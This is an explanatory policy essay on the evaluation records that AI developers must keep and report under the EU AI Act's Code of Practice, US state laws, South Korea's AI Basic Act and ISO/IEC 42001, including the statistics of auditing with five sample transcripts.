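Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. They note that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

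Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for each model. Measure 7.3 sets out the test evidence it has to contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks;
- how the signatory ran and scored each evaluation, what the tasks were, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities;
- how the scores compare with those of people, where applicable, and across model versions and test settings;
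- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had.

This is much closer to a full evaluation record than anything in Annex XI. A signatory that changes its harness between versions will struggle to provide the comparison of scores unless it has stored the settings for both.

The signatory decides which results are "relevant". Suppose a developer runs 12 tests of whether its model can help with cyberattacks, gets worrying scores on two, and argues that those two were badly designed and therefore irrelevant. The AI Office could challenge that argument only if it knew the tests existed, so it has good reason to ask for the complete list of runs as well as the report.

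Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. A signatory acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim one. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test results, so the AI Office may not see those results until three weeks after the release.

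Signatories also have to update the report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. The public usually gets a summary at most.

### What five random samples can show

Sample transcripts let the AI Office see what a test looked like. A reader can learn from five transcripts whether the tasks were realistic and the instructions clear, and may notice that the grader gave credit for nonsensical answers. Samples are much less useful for finding faults that occur only some of the time.

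If a share p of the outputs has a fault, the chance that at least one of five random samples has it is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

A fault that occurs in 10% of outputs has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of appearing at least once in five independent outputs. For a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, the chance is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
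|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Five clean samples are therefore weak evidence that a test was sound. Even if 45% of the outputs were faulty, there would be a 5% chance of drawing five good ones. Five samples are also too few to estimate how common a fault is. If one of the five has it, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The evidence is weaker still if the reader overlooks some faults.

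Pooling samples from several evaluations makes a fault easier to detect only if the fault affects more than one of them. Suppose a report covers 40 evaluations with five samples each, and a bug in the developer's scaffold spoils 1% of outputs in every evaluation. The chance of seeing the bug at least once in the 200 samples is 87%. If the bug affects only one evaluation, only that evaluation's five samples can reveal it, and the chance falls to 5%.

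The signatory also draws the samples, and the Code has no check on whether the draw was random. If 20% of the transcripts are embarrassing, a single draw of five has a 33% chance of containing none. A signatory that secretly draws three times and sends the best set raises that chance to 70%. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of transcripts and then choosing the numbers itself.

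Measure 7.3 has two safeguards against these weaknesses. The signatory must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected. The AI Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large" number of random samples afterwards. If it wants to find faults that occur in 1% of outputs, it should ask for about 300.

The signatory can supply them only if it still has the transcripts. If it kept the smallest sensible sample, a random 100 transcripts from each old test, the AI Office would have a 63% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of outputs. That is far better than 5%, but not enough to rule the fault out.

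### Evidence that companies can compile later

Measure 10.1 contains the best legal argument against centralising. It divides the remaining evidence into two lists and treats them differently.

The first list requires signatories to write and keep up to date detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, its evaluations (including results and strategies), and its safety mitigations. They keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

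The second list covers the processes, measures and key decisions in a signatory's risk assessment and mitigation, and its reasons for choosing a particular best practice or newer method. Signatories have to "keep track of" any of this information that the first list doesn't cover. They don't have to collect it "in one medium or place", and can compile it when the AI Office asks.

The permission to compile later therefore covers decisions and justifications, but not the description of evaluations and results, which must already exist. The sentence on ten-year retention comes before the second list, so it is doubtful whether it applies to decisions.

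There are good reasons for this permission. Decisions about risk are recorded in board minutes, emails, legal advice and comments on code. If staff copied all of it into one system, each document would exist in two versions, and someone would eventually have to work out which was authoritative. A single file containing every known weakness of a model and every argument about it would also be very valuable to a thief. The AI Office might never ask for the documents, in which case the work would be wasted. A developer with 30 employees could reasonably prefer to spend the time on testing.

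Even the first list requires only a current description of the evaluations, so the developer could leave the logs and transcripts with the teams that made them. Neither the Code nor the Act requires anyone to build a central store.

A developer may be entitled to compile its evidence later, but the source material has to survive until then. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, and the AI Office asks in 2033 why it used one testing method rather than another. The engineer who chose the method left in 2029, and the company's chat system deletes messages after two years, so the developer has nothing left from which to compile an answer.

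Samwald and colleagues recognise this danger in serious incidents. A recital in the Code warns that the relevant information is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. After a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, a signatory has only five days from becoming aware of the model's involvement to send a first report. It keeps the incident records for at least five years.

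The permission is therefore a strong argument against putting everything in one store, but only a weak argument against a shared index. An index with one line per decision, giving its date, its owner and the location of the documents, takes little work to maintain and copies nothing sensitive. It is also hard to see how a company could "keep track of" its key decisions without such an index or something similar.

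### California, New York and South Korea

American state laws rely more on publication than on stored test files. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Before releasing a new model, these companies must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

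SB 53 does not generally require developers to keep raw test results. Developers can remove trade secrets or security details from a published document, but the law's retention rule requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. The public therefore sees more than it does in Europe, while officials have less of a right to the underlying records.

New York nearly adopted a much stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. This would have been the clearest legal requirement anywhere for evaluation records that let outsiders check a score. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments based on California's law, which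 has no such requirement.

Federal policy has made both laws less certain. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling could displace the laws, so the order itself isn't a reason for developers to delete records.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is more like the European approach. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare and lending, must write and keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. The Act leaves the details to government rules. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can also demand documents and inspect a company it suspects of breaking the law.

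A developer that sells in all these places could keep one set of records and produce a different report for each authority. It should keep the records for the longest period that applies to it and describe each test in as much detail as the most demanding authority requires. For a general-purpose model with systemic risk, both requirements probably come from the EU's Code.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

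ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. An organisation that follows it must keep documented evidence of its monitoring and measurement, but the standard doesn't set a retention period or prescribe a format for test results.

An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not any particular AI product. An insurer could hold one and still sell a pricing tool that had failed half its tests, as long as the insurer had followed its own procedures for handling the failures.

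The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. For that, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Writing these standards has been slow, and the lack of finished ones was one of the Commission's reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. The first draft to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025.

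A provider can start keeping records before these standards are available. Where no harmonised standard applies, Annex IV requires a detailed description of how the provider met each requirement. This takes more work, and the provider has to justify its own choice of tests. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, the Act also lets it report shortcomings in a standard as a cause.

### Which fields meet which duties

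A company can use one evaluation record for several legal duties. The second column of the table covers the EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems, and the third covers the EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Part of the record | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Annex IV, point 1 | Measure 7.1 |
| Test procedure and data | Annex IV, point 2(g) | Annex XI; Measure 7.3 |
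| Metric and the reason for it | Annex IV, points 2(g) and 4 | Annex XI; Measure 7.3 |
| Overall score | Annex IV, point 3; Article 13 | Annex XI; Measure 7.3 |
| Score for each group of people | Annex IV, point 3 | Not named |
| Prompts, scaffold and other settings | Not named, but arguably part of the procedure | Measure 7.3 |
| Item-level results or transcripts | "Test logs" in Annex IV, point 2(g) | At least five samples under Measure 7.3 |
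| Who ran the test | Signature under Annex IV, point 2(g) | Measures 7.3 and 7.4 |
| Tests after a change | Article 11; Annex IV, point 6 | Measure 7.6 |
| Decision that relied on the score | Not named | Measures 7.2 and 10.1 |
| Hash or other proof against alteration | Not named | Not named |
| Retention | Ten years under Article 18 | Ten years under Measure 10.1 |

The largest gap is in the second-last row. None of these provisions requires a hash, a witnessed log or a plan registered before the test. A company could meet all of them with files that an administrator can edit at will.

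A file can also satisfy every row and still describe an unsafe system, because the Act sets no general pass mark. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate. Suppose the insurer tests its pricing tool on 2,000 old applications, and the tool puts 1,840 (92%) in the right risk band. The report is dated and signed, and the insurer publishes the 92% figure in its instructions for use.

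Twenty of the applicants had a rare heart condition, and the tool got only 12 of them right. If the insurer had reported this group separately, the file would show an accuracy of 60%. The insurer instead broke its results down by age and sex, which seemed reasonable, and those figures all looked fine.

Article 82 of the Act covers such cases. An authority can find that a high-risk system complies with the law but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must then make the company remove the risk by a deadline. To do that, the insurer might have to send every application that mentions the condition to a human underwriter. If it kept its item-level results, it could find the eight errors the same day and check whether the tool had made similar ones with real customers, but with only the signed report it would have to run the test again.
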